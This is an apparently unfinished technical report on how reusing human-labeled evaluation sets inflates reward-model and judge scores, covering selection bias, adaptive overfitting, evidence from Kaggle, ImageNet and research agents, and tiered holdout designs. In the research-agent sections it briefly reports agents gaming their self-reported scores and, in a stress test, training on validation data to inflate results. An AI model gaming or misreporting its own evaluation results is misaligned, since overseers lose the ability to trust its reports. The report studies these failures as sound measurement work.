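# Query budgets, tiered holdouts and rotation schedules for human-labeled evaluation sets

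## What a human-labeled evaluation set measures and how reuse biases it

A human-labeled evaluation set is a collection of items with human judgments attached, which a team uses to measure a system but not to train it. In work on language models, the typical item is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Teams evaluate several kinds of system against these sets. A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and the policy is the model trained to earn high scores from it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge model is a language model that a team prompts to grade or compare outputs in place of a person.

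Human labels cost money and take time to collect, so teams reuse them. A query is any use of the evaluation set that returns information to the people or programs developing the system. That information can be a percentage to two decimals or just the fact that version 14 did not pass. The more it shapes later versions, the less the set serves as an independent test of them.

### Two uses of human labels

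Stored labels can score any number of reward models or judge models at no new labeling cost. Scoring another model takes only computing time, because the responses and human verdicts stay the same. A reward model assigns a number to each response in a stored comparison, and it agrees with the person if it gives the higher number to the response the person chose. Its score is the share of comparisons on which it agrees.

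Public benchmarks for reward models work this way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists 2,985 prompts and 5,970 responses for RewardBench, an early benchmark, and 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses for PPE, the benchmark it introduces. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human prompts instead of prompts from existing evaluations. Models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench. The new items were meant to be harder, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting.

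Unlike a reward model, a policy writes its own responses, which no person has judged yet. Twenty versions of a reward model can share 1,000 stored labels, but comparing twenty versions of a policy with a baseline on 1,000 prompts each requires 20,000 new labels. Developers use judge models largely to avoid collecting those labels. The judge grades the policy's outputs, and developers check the judge against the stored human labels, which concentrates reuse on the stored set.

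Agreement with stored labels is also only a proxy for what a team wants from a reward model, which is a better policy after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their own benchmark correlate highly with performance in later use, both when a reward model picks the best of several responses and when it trains a policy. A set can therefore measure agreement accurately without predicting which reward model will train a better policy. This mismatch can arise without any reuse, and new labels of the same kind would not fix it.

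### Sampling error

What a team wants to know from the set is the population score, the score a system would get on unlimited fresh items from the same source. A score on 1,000 items only estimates it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. For items that a system gets either right or wrong, the standard error of the score is then

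standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of items the system gets right and n is the number of items. With 1,000 comparisons and a true agreement of 70%, this comes to √(0.21/1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 points. If the observed score is 70%, the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from about 67.2% to 72.8%. Halving the error takes four times as many labels.

The formula assumes independent items, but many preference sets contain several response pairs from the same prompt. Ignoring this grouping can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 from the plain formula.

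When a team builds a single system without reference to the evaluation set, sampling error is as likely to make its score slightly too low as slightly too high, but reusing the set pushes the error upward. The optimism gap is the score on the reused set minus the population score, and it can arise in two ways.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose a team trains 50 reward models, each with a true agreement of 70%, and scores each of them once on the same 1,000 comparisons. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but the highest is biased upward because the team picked it for being high. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, that is 3.3 points, so the winning model would average 73.3% on this set and 70% on fresh items.

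This selection bias grows slowly. Under the same assumptions it is about 2.2 points for 10 candidates and 4.7 points for 1,000.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption here. Reward models that share a base model and most of their training data tend to fail on the same items, so their scores are correlated. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found high correlation among the scores of the top 50 submissions to a Kaggle machine learning contest on photo quality, which they attributed to related classifiers failing on roughly the same labels. If the scores of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the expected bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.75 the 3.3 points become 1.6. Real differences in quality also reduce the bias, because a candidate that is five points better than the rest will usually win with or without luck, and luck then adds little to its score.

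### Letting the answers shape the next version

In the example of the 50 reward models, all the candidates existed before anyone saw a score. Development rarely goes like that. A team sees version 7 beat version 6, keeps the change to the data filter that separated them, and builds version 8 on top. This is adaptive use: choosing the next version in light of earlier answers from the same set. Blum and Hardt write it as

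f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

where f_t is the version at step t, R_t is its reported score, and A is whatever procedure the developers follow. The earlier scores depend on the particular items in the set. Version t depends on the scores, so it depends on the items as well, even if none of them ever entered its training. The usual error formulas no longer apply to it, because they require a system that is independent of the data that test it. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives the example of an internal benchmark on which a company tests improvements before deployment. Model selection and the search for good training settings run against it again and again, and eventually it may become unreliable.

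Blum and Hardt showed how large the gap can get with a procedure for a developer who knows nothing about the task. Suppose the evaluation set has 1,000 comparisons, each with a hidden label, A or B. The developer submits a list of 1,000 random guesses and receives its score. The score is usually near 50%, with a standard error of 1.58 points and an average distance from 50% of about 1.3 points. Swapping every A and B turns a list that scores 48.7% into one that scores 51.3%, so both are equally useful. The developer therefore submits 250 random lists and swaps the labels in each one that scored under 50%, which leaves 250 lists that average about 51.3%. For each comparison, the developer's final answer is the label that most of these lists give.

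The vote combines many small advantages into a large one. On each item, correct votes outnumber wrong ones by an average of 6.3 out of 250. The standard deviation of that lead is √250, or about 15.8 votes. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive about 66% of the time, so the combined list scores about 66%. With 1,000 random lists, the average lead is 25 votes, the standard deviation is 32, and the score rises to about 79%. With only 50 lists, the score is still 57%.

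The flipping step comes from the code in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017). The 2015 version discards the lists that score below half, which loses usable information and gives a smaller gain. The table compares both methods with selecting the best single list. The figures are expected values for 1,000 items.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Vote, low scorers discarded | Vote, low scorers flipped | Population score |
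|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 54% | 61% | 66% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 79% | 50% |

Throughout this process, the developer has learned nothing about what people prefer. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The score on those 4,000 improved steadily with the number of submissions, but the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000. In the 2017 paper, Hardt proves that when the labels are coin flips, any function the procedure produces has a population score of exactly one half.

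When candidates are fixed in advance, the largest error across k queries on n items grows roughly as √((log k)/n). When candidates are chosen using earlier results, it can grow as √(k/n), and this difference is the reason to limit queries. Two-way comparisons are the most vulnerable to bias from reuse. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case bias is smaller when each item has more possible answers.

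The coin-flip arithmetic also applies to meaningless variations on a good model. Suppose two reward models each score 70% and disagree on 200 of the 1,000 items. One of the two must be right on each disputed item. A mixture that takes the first model's answer on a random half of the disputed items and the second model's on the rest will also score about 70%. If a team tries 250 such mixtures and combines them by the flip-and-vote procedure, it gets about 163 of the disputed items right instead of 100. The reported score rises to about 76%, while the population score stays at 70%. A team that tries many small changes with no real effect, keeps the ones that raised the score and merges them is using a weak form of this procedure. Ordinary development fits the set far less efficiently, and measured overfitting is often small, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) point out in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens)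 Doesn't Overfit*.

Each new version of a policy needs new responses and new human verdicts, which gives partial protection against overfitting to the evaluation set. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the set and a part that comes from variation in the score on a given question. New responses and verdicts redraw only the second part. A team that tunes its policy against the same 500 prompts for a year can therefore still fit those prompts, even though it pays for new labels every time.

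### Why hiding the items is not enough

The developer can carry out the majority-vote procedure without reading a prompt, a response or a label. Hardt's 2017 proof uses random functions of the item in place of random lists. The developer could submit a program that picks A or B by scrambling the text of each comparison, and an evaluation server could run it without releasing the items. The vote would work just as well, because the scores provide all the information it needs.

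A cruder method recovers labels one at a time from exact scores. If a developer changes only one answer in a set of 1,000 items, the score moves by 0.1 points, and the direction of the change reveals that item's label. About 1,000 such queries recover all the labels. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which studies such exploits, recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the scoring system never reported accuracy.

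Hiding the items does prevent contamination, a separate fault in which the items or their labels enter training. A reward model may train on a web copy of the evaluation comparisons, or a developer may paste some of them into a judge model's prompt as worked examples. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, defines leakage strictly, counting test data as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model.

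Bertran and colleagues tested automated research agents with and without direct access to validation data. In the main runs, the agents built models for eight tasks, including a reward model with 160,000 human comparisons for training and 5,000 for validation. The validation items were absent from the agents' workspace, and the agents received only a score or a single bit indicating whether a model had improved on the best so far. This arrangement prevented contamination but still allowed adaptive overfitting. In a stress test, the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. Because the instructions also changed, access alone may not explain the whole gap.

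Contamination can bias the result of the first query, whereas adaptive overfitting requires answers from earlier queries. A model trained on leaked items will score too high even if its developers never queried the set, while adaptive bias affects only versions whose developers used the answers. If one team has queried a set 500 times, the set still gives an unbiased score for a reward model from outsiders who saw neither the items nor the answers. But comparing that model with the team's own would favor the team's model.

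## How much reuse has distorted scores in practice

A developer who deliberately exploits a reused set of 1,000 comparisons can raise a score by 16 points in 250 queries while learning nothing about the task. Ordinary development has inflated scores far less, typically by under one point in the largest study of reused and fresh scores. Most of the evidence on ordinary development comes from large evaluation sets and from people who chose what to try next, whereas a reward-training loop may have only a few thousand two-way labels and a program that chooses the next version.

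### New test sets for old image benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Then they scored existing models on the old and new sets.

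Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drop has three possible components:

old score − new score = optimism gap + difference between the two sources + sampling error of the new set

With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point at 95% confidence, so it can't explain the drop. To separate the other two components, Recht and colleagues compared many models. Each point gained on the old set went with 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Overfitting should have made each of those gains less than a point, because researchers had tuned the later models through more rounds of testing on the old set, which should have inflated their scores the most.

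The authors concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop. They also noted that the slope would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Ruling that out would require a fresh set from exactly the same source, such as an unused random sample of the original collection.

Small choices in labeling changed scores a great deal. For ImageNet, the team asked crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, and recorded the share of workers who picked each one. On a test set with an average share of 0.73, scores were 11.8 points lower than on the original set. They were 3.2 points lower on a set with an average of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on one with an average of 0.93. All three sets came from the same pool of correctly labeled photographs. A team that collects new preference labels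 can expect the same difficulty, because different annotators or harder prompts may lower scores even without overfitting.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, mostly avoid the problem of a changed source because Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see only their public scores until the contest ends, when the private scores are revealed and decide the winner. The public score minus the private score therefore estimates the optimism gap.

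Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused on the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In the four of these with the most submissions, the two scores differed little, even among the top 10% of submissions by public score.

| Contest | Public labels | Submissions | Difference among the top 10% |
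|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 249,344 | 35,247 | Close to zero |
| Insurance purchases | 59,657 | 24,532 | Public score about 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 3,171 | 24,263 | Public score about 1 point too low |
| Product images | 530,455 | 5,859 | Close to zero |

The speech contest is the most relevant to a small preference set. Contestants queried 3,171 labels more than 24,000 times, but the public scores of the best submissions did not overstate their private scores. Blum and Hardt found that the leading submissions in the photo-quality contest, which had 3,600 public labels and 1,785 valid submissions, did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part.

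Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were larger than a random split would produce. They were larger in most of the four contests, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting may have occurred. But the effects were typically under one point, and with very large test sets even a tiny difference is statistically detectable.

Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps, and the authors set them aside as outliers. One had a split that was not random. Another had about 4,000 test items, all from recordings of only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 items, and two had private sets of 100 and 209 items. These are sound reasons not to blame reuse, since small sets give noisy scores. But the exclusions also remove the contests most like a small preference set, or a larger one built from a handful of annotators. Based on the pattern across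 contests, the authors suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, but said a reliable recommendation would need broader study.

Contestants also had a reason not to chase the public score, because doing so risked losing on the private one. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to the review *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The team finished first on the public ranking and eighth on the private one, and its public results had a sharp peak that did not appear in the private results. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests AI agents on Kaggle contests, uses private rankings because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

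### Research agents that search on a validation set

Automated agents can run the same loop of training, scoring and revising without a person. In the main experiment by Bertran and colleagues, an agent built on Claude Opus edited a training program, trained a model and received its score on hidden validation data. For up to several hundred rounds, it kept changes that raised the score and reversed the others. The researchers also kept a separate hidden holdout set that played no part in the search. On all eight tasks, validation and holdout results stayed close throughout.

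The researchers then asked how much information was needed to convey a successful strategy. Each time the agent reached a new best score, a second agent read its records and summarized the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A third agent started with only this summary, the training data and some starter code. If the first agent's gain came from quirks of particular validation items, the third agent should fail to reproduce it, because so short a summary has little room for such details and the third agent has no validation data to apply them to.

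The rebuilt model passed if its validation result was no more than 5% worse than the original's, in relative terms. With 32-token summaries, 38 of 41 strategies passed. The three failures were on image tasks, where the summary left out details the new agent needed. Without a summary, new agents performed about as well as the first agent had on its first attempt, so the summaries contained the information behind the later improvements.

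The theory behind the test gives only a weak guarantee. For n validation items, a limit of B tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, the error for the rebuilt model is at most

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

with probability 1 − δ, provided the loss on each item lies between 0 and 1. With 5,000 items, 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 19 points. The formula treats every possible string of tokens as equally likely, when real summaries use a small stock of familiar terms. It also covers only the rebuilt model. A close match with the original is evidence about the original, without being a bound on its error.

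#### The result for human preferences

One of the eight tasks measured reuse directly on human preference labels. The agent used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about which of two responses is more helpful or harmless, to train a reward model based on the small language model GPT-2. The validation and holdout sets had 5,000 comparisons each. Validation and holdout results rose and fell together, and all four of the agent's successive best strategies passed the rebuilding test with both 32 and 64 tokens.

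That pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The score was log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the reward model gave to the response the person chose. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.693. The agent's first model scored 0.672 on the holdout set, roughly what a model would get by being 60% confident in every choice and right 60% of the time. A 5% margin around 0.672 reaches 0.706, so a model that always answers 50%, using no information about human preferences, could pass at that level. The close match between validation and holdout results is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the margin.

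The result also comes from an early stage of development. Four strategies improved a small model, with each training run limited to minutes. When a model is weak, a good change brings a large real gain, and luck has little effect on which change is chosen. Luck matters more later, when most candidates differ by a fraction of a point.

*MS MARCO* (2021) examines a search-engine benchmark that also relies on human judgments, in this case of whether documents are relevant to a query. The system that led the public ranking, based on 5,793 queries, came third or fourth on average when the researchers resampled 45 private queries. With so few private queries, it isn't possible to tell whether the drop came from overfitting or chance.

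#### What happened when agents could see the labels

In Bertran and colleagues' stress test, which produced gaps above 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents trained on the validation data in every task. For the reward model, they fine-tuned on the validation comparisons. The researchers had made some of the other tasks easier to exploit by shrinking the validation set or adding label errors. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200. They kept all 5,000 comparisons in the preference set.

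The rebuilding test, now with 128 tokens, caught all 38 cases of overfitting and raised a false alarm at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. But its threshold for overfitting was high. A classifier that gets 70% of fresh items right would have to score above 77% on the reused items to count as overfit, so an inflation of five points would not count.

Because this was contamination, the agents did not have to infer anything from scores. The experiment therefore leaves out the case closest to reward training, in which a search optimizes hard for a higher score with access only to the score. The agents in the main runs received a milder instruction, to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them.

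Other work on research agents reports more problems. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), earlier experiments by Toledo and colleagues showed that agents' medal rates were 9 to 13 percentage points higher when the researchers picked the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes the difference partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores. Some of the difference would arise even with a fresh validation set, because picking by test score also favors submissions that got lucky on the test set. *FML-bench* (2026) has a similar measurement problem because it compares agents by the absolute difference between validation and test improvement, which grows with sampling error as well as with overfitting.

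### Why the damage has been small

Several explanations fit the mild results, and each depends on conditions that a reward-training loop may not meet.

ImageNet's 1,000 possible labels protected it. Feldman and colleagues designed attacks on its 50,000 test images, starting from a good existing model, and the best one inflated the score by about 3 points with 5,000 queries. It worked by narrowing each image to the model's two most likely labels. Preference comparisons have only two possible answers to begin with. Against 3,000 comparisons, 5,000 queries using the flip-and-vote procedure would raise the score of a list of coin flips from 50% to about 85%. The comparison is rough because one attack starts from a good model and the other from coin flips, but a preference set clearly lacks ImageNet's protection.

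Another explanation is that developers attend only to clear improvements. Blum and Hardt showed that a set can safely support many more queries if developers learn only when a version has clearly beaten the best so far, and suggested that researchers may already work roughly this way. Bertran's agents came close to this, reversing every change that failed to raise the score, and they did no worse when told only whether a model had improved. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved better bounds for developers who gradually forget old results or who rely heavily on their earliest ones. A search program that stores every score and fits a model to the whole history has none of these habits unless its designers impose them.

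Improvements are also harder to detect with a few thousand noisy labels. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong at random. A version that gains two points of agreement with the correct labels then gains only one point on the recorded labels, while the sampling error stays about the same. A loop that accepts every apparent gain will therefore accept more versions that scored higher only by chance.

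The rebuilding test supports a further explanation, that successful strategies are short. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, note that k bits can describe at most 2^k models, so a short description leaves few chances for a model to do well by luck. The largest error grows only as √(k/n). By the same inequality as the token formula above, a 100-bit strategy has an error of at most 2.7 points on 50,000 items and 11 points on 3,000, with 95% confidence. The description must be written for a reader who knows the field but has learned nothing from the evaluation set.

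This protection should hold for a reward model whose developers chose a base model, a learning rate and a data mixture. It weakens when the search involves thousands of small decisions, such as keeping or dropping individual training examples according to their effect on the score, merging many checkpoints with separately tuned weights, or repeatedly adding rules to a judge model's prompt. The final recipe then takes many more bits to describe, many of which may come from the evaluation set. A team can check for this by giving a short version of the recipe to someone without access to the scores and seeing whether that person can reproduce the gain.

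Similarity among candidate models is the protection most likely to carry over. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 ImageNet models and found that two of them were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes were independent, the expected agreement would be 62%. Among CIFAR-10 models from an automated search over network designs, agreement was about 97.5%. Such similarity reduces selection bias, as in the earlier example of 50 reward models.

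Mania and colleagues calculated how much the similarity between models helps on ImageNet. By the standard formula, a team with 50,000 images can test 257,397 models fixed in advance and have a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the truth. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. A set of 3,000 comparisons can't meet the same standard for even one model, because the 95% interval around a score of 70% is already 1.6 points each way. Similarity reduces the extra error from reuse but not this sampling error.

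Reuse makes a large difference to selection. Suppose a search tries 200 reward models on 3,000 comparisons, and each model has a true agreement of 70%. If their mistakes are independent, the winner's score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. If every pair of models is both right or both wrong on 95% of the comparisons, the excess falls to about 0.8 points. These estimates assume that the search doesn't combine candidates based on their scores, which could increase the excess. A team choosing between reward models that differ by five points can tolerate errors of this size. A loop that accepts gains of half a point needs stricter limits, because selection alone can inflate the winner's score by more than that.

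## Dividing the labels into development, validation and sealed test sets

Developers need to read a model's individual mistakes to find out what is wrong with it, but only labels that played no part in building the model can give it an unbiased score. One set cannot serve both purposes for long, so teams divide their labels into tiers and make the heaviest use of those whose scores they don't rely on for important decisions.

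| | Development set | Validation set | Sealed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to fix or try next | Which candidate to keep | Whether to release |
| What developers see | Items, labels and scores | A limited answer, such as pass or fail | The release result |
| Frequency of use | Unlimited | A fixed number of queries | Once per release |
| Size depends on | How rare the failures of interest are | The smallest difference that matters, and the number of queries | The precision the release decision needs |

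Only the annotators and the few people who run the evaluation should have access to the items and labels in the validation and sealed test sets.

### The tiers in a reward-training loop

Most daily work belongs on the development set. When a judge model disagrees with the human labels, an engineer reads the disputed comparisons, notices that the judge favors longer answers, and adds a rule to its prompt. After a few dozen such edits, the prompt is fitted to these items, and the judge's agreement with the labels on them overstates its agreement on fresh ones. This does no harm as long as nobody treats the development-set agreement as a result. The set should be large enough to include rare failures. To collect about 20 examples of a failure that affects 2% of comparisons, the engineer needs about 1,000 comparisons.

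Automated choices during training, such as which checkpoint to keep, should also use the development set. Evaluating ten checkpoints from each of twenty training runs takes 200 queries, which could use up the validation set's query budget before anyone has compared two finished models.

The validation set is for choosing between finished reward models. A team might train a dozen, drop all but three based on their development results, and submit those to the people who run the evaluation. The developers learn which one did best, or only whether any of them beat the current model. The team decides in advance how many of these queries to allow, using the formulas in the next section.

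The team uses the sealed test set to decide whether a new reward model, judge model or policy replaces the one in use. It should write down the acceptance rule before anyone runs the test. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes an automated search for more efficient agent software, freezes both the candidate and the acceptance rule before the final evaluation, and doesn't start another round of optimization if the candidate fails. If developers could adjust a failed candidate and resubmit it, the sealed test would become a second validation set.

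For a policy, the sealed set consists of prompts, and people must still label the policy's responses for each release. Running a judge model on the sealed prompts during development also counts as a query, even though it requires no human labels.

Splits of public preference datasets often follow fixed proportions rather than the precision a decision requires. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models that learn from weaker ones, lists splits for four datasets, each with a validation set a tenth the size of the training set and an even smaller test set. Its HelpSteer3 split has 17,708 comparisons for training, 1,771 for validation and 915 for testing. With 915 comparisons, the 95% interval around a score of 70% is 3 points each way. Narrowing it to 2 points each way would take about 2,000 test comparisons, regardless of the training set's size.

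A team can also wait to set the size of the sealed test set until it knows how close the finalists are. *Phase 1 final evaluation question* describes an AIcrowd contest whose organizers generate new test items after each phase, using enough of them to separate the leading entries reliably. A team with human labels could order its final batch in the same way, but it would have to wait for the annotators.

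#### Whether the third tier is worth its labels

Each additional tier makes the others smaller. Dividing 3,000 comparisons into three equal sets widens the 95% interval around a score of 70% from ±1.6 to ±2.8 percentage points.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from a separate set for the final choice. It divided the labeled data from 30 Kaggle contests into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during an agent's search and 10% for choosing the final submission. Choosing by the search labels gave almost the same results as choosing by the labels not used in the search. This suggests that the problems reported with earlier agents came more from noise, such as lucky splits and bugs in the agents' scoring code, than from reusing labels. *AIRA2* adds that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

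The sealed test set therefore serves mainly as a check on the validation set. Without it, a team has no direct way to notice when repeated use of the validation set has made its scores unreliable. The case for a sealed test set is weakest for a team with few labels and few planned queries, which may do better with two larger sets.

### Splitting one random sample

A team should pool its comparisons and assign them to tiers at random, because scores from different tiers are comparable only if the tiers contain the same kind of items. Teams usually collect labels in waves, and if labels keep arriving, each wave should be spread across all the tiers. Using January's comparisons for development and June's for the sealed test is simpler, but by June users may be asking different questions, and a better policy may be writing pairs of responses that are harder to tell apart. A reward model that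 scores 74% on the January labels and 70% on the June labels then appears to have overfitted by four points, even if no one has queried either set.

Random assignment has to keep all comparisons from the same prompt or conversation in one tier. A preference set often contains several response pairs for one prompt, or successive turns of one conversation, and shuffling individual comparisons scatters them across the tiers. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) set aside 24,806 preference pairs for a final confirmation, then removed the 9% whose prompts also appeared in the training, validation or test data, leaving 22,561.

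Suppose a team keeps test pairs whose prompts also appear in its reward model's training data, and they make up 9% of the test set. If the model gets 90% of those pairs right because of the overlap and 70% of the others, it scores 71.8%. On a later test set without repeated prompts, it scores 70%. The team may blame the 1.8-point drop on too many queries, when the repeated prompts had made the first set too easy from the start.

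*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* matched prompts by their text, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. This method misses paraphrases and prompts built from a common template, so a team that knows where its prompts came from should also group them by user or template. It should also check for overlapping datasets, such as UltraFeedback and UltraFeedback-Binarized, two versions of one source that were both in the paper's collection.

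Differences between annotators can produce larger gaps. Suppose a reward model picks the correct response 80% of the time. If annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons at random, the model agrees with 74% of the recorded labels, and if they mislabel 20%, it agrees with 68%. A team that gives the development set to careful annotators and the sealed test to hurried ones would see a six-point drop without any overfitting, while the reverse assignment could hide six points of real overfitting.

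The instructions and the treatment of close calls have to match across tiers for the same reason. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* removes pairs in which both responses received the same score. A team that did this in only one tier would make that tier easier. Using one annotator pool throughout makes the tiers comparable, but if the pool has only seven people, their habits will affect the labels in every tier, and comparing results between tiers won't reveal this.

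The split should stay fixed once it is made. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let agents make their own splits and report their own scores, performance stopped improving after the first day. The researchers then fixed the split, hid the labels and scored every candidate themselves. After 72 hours, the agents ranked above 76% of the human contestants on average, compared with 56% under self-reporting. The researchers made all three changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much the fixed split contributed.

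#### Checking the split before using it

A team can measure built-in differences between tiers by scoring several outside models, whose developers never saw the data, on every tier before development starts. If these models average two points lower on the validation set than on the development set, two points of any later gap between the two sets probably come from differences in the items.

Chance also produces gaps. For two independent sets of n₁ and n₂ items, and a system with the same true score p on both,

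standard error of the gap = √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With the HelpSteer3 sizes of 1,771 and 915 and a true score of 70%, the standard error of the gap is 1.9 points, so a gap of up to 3.7 points is consistent with chance at 95% confidence. Subtracting the gap for the outside models also removes some of this noise, because models tend to fail on the same items.

### Which gap calls for which new set

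*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) presents software that compares tiers after every new version. Its "validation set" works as a development set because developers can read everything in it. Its "test set" is hidden but used in every check, so this report would call it a validation set. The rest of this description calls them the open set and the hidden set.

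The software encrypts the hidden set, and only the labelers can decrypt it. At the start, developers state how many versions they plan to test, what error they can tolerate and what chance of a larger error they accept. The software calculates how many hidden labels this requires and requests them from the labelers. It scores each new version on both sets and reports only the range that contains the difference between the two scores, such as 0 to 5 points.

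The design rests on dividing the total error into two parts:

open score − population score = (open score − hidden score) + (hidden score − population score)

The software measures the difference between the open and hidden scores. Because nobody knows the population score, the software instead requires enough hidden labels, given the planned number of versions, to keep the difference between the hidden and population scores within the tolerance with high probability. For example, suppose a model scores 78% on the open set, the reported range for the difference between its open and hidden scores is 0 to 5 points, and the tolerance is 1 point. Its population score should then lie within 6 points of 78%.

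A large difference between the open and hidden scores means developers have fitted the items they can read, so they need a new open set. The hidden set needs replacing when the planned number of versions runs out, even if nothing looks wrong, because its error can't be observed. The labelers then supply a new one, and developers can use the old one for error analysis.

For ten versions, five possible ranges, a tolerance of 1 point and 99% confidence, the guarantee requires a hidden set of 108,000 labels. Using a new hidden set for every version would require 380,000 in total. With a tolerance of 3 points, the formula gives about 12,000, which is still more than many preference test sets contain. The guarantee also assumes that labelers and developers don't exchange information outside the system, and that the source of the items doesn't change.

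The software allows the open set to come from a different source than the hidden one. In that case, there may be a large gap between the scores on the two sets from the first version, and a new open set from the same source as the old one won't remove it. The growth of the gap since the first version is a better sign of overfitting than its size.

With three tiers, the same reasoning applies twice. Suppose the sets are large enough that chance differences are negligible, and outside models score the same on all three. A reward model that scores 81% on development, 75% on validation and 74% on the sealed test has overfitted the development set, but the validation set is still reliable. If the scores are 81%, 80% and 74%, it has overfitted the validation set too. The team has no higher tier to check the sealed test against, so it has to rely on a count of the test's uses or collect fresh labels.

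### Tier designs at public benchmarks

Benchmark organizers face the same problem with developers they don't employ. The VQA Challenge (2021), a contest in answering questions about images, divided its hidden test data into four parts. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, publishes some of its tasks and withholds two other sets. The table gives VQA's 2021 rules and ARC Prize's current policy.

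| Benchmark | Tier | Purpose | Access limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | Test-dev | Debugging and validation | 10 submissions a day |
| VQA | Test-standard | Results in papers and on the public ranking | 1 submission a day, 5 in total |
| VQA | Test-challenge | Choosing the winners | 1 submission a day, 5 in total, with results after the deadline |
| VQA | Test-reserve | Checking for overfitting | No results revealed |
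| ARC-AGI | Public | Research and development | None |
| ARC-AGI | Semi-private | Testing leading commercial models | At most $10,000 per run, and model providers may not retain the data |
| ARC-AGI | Private | Ranking contest entries | A small number of trusted parties |

In the two months between the launch of the VQA contest and its deadline, the daily limit on test-dev allowed a team about 600 submissions, while the total limit on test-standard allowed only five. Test-dev therefore offered little protection against overfitting, and the organizers didn't rely on it for results. If a method scored very differently on test-standard and test-reserve, they investigated.

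ARC Prize calls its middle tier semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. ARC Prize requires the company to agree not to keep any data, but still expects some leakage over time. It tells providers not to use the evaluation as a development tool, and it chooses which models to test. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

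Contest entries go through a stricter procedure. In 2025, contestants saw their standing on the semi-private tasks, while the private tasks decided the prizes (ARC Prize, 2025). Under the rules of ARC Prize (2026), entries run without internet access, and contestants must publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, so they can't keep revising a secret entry in response to those scores.

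#### What the organizers read from the gaps

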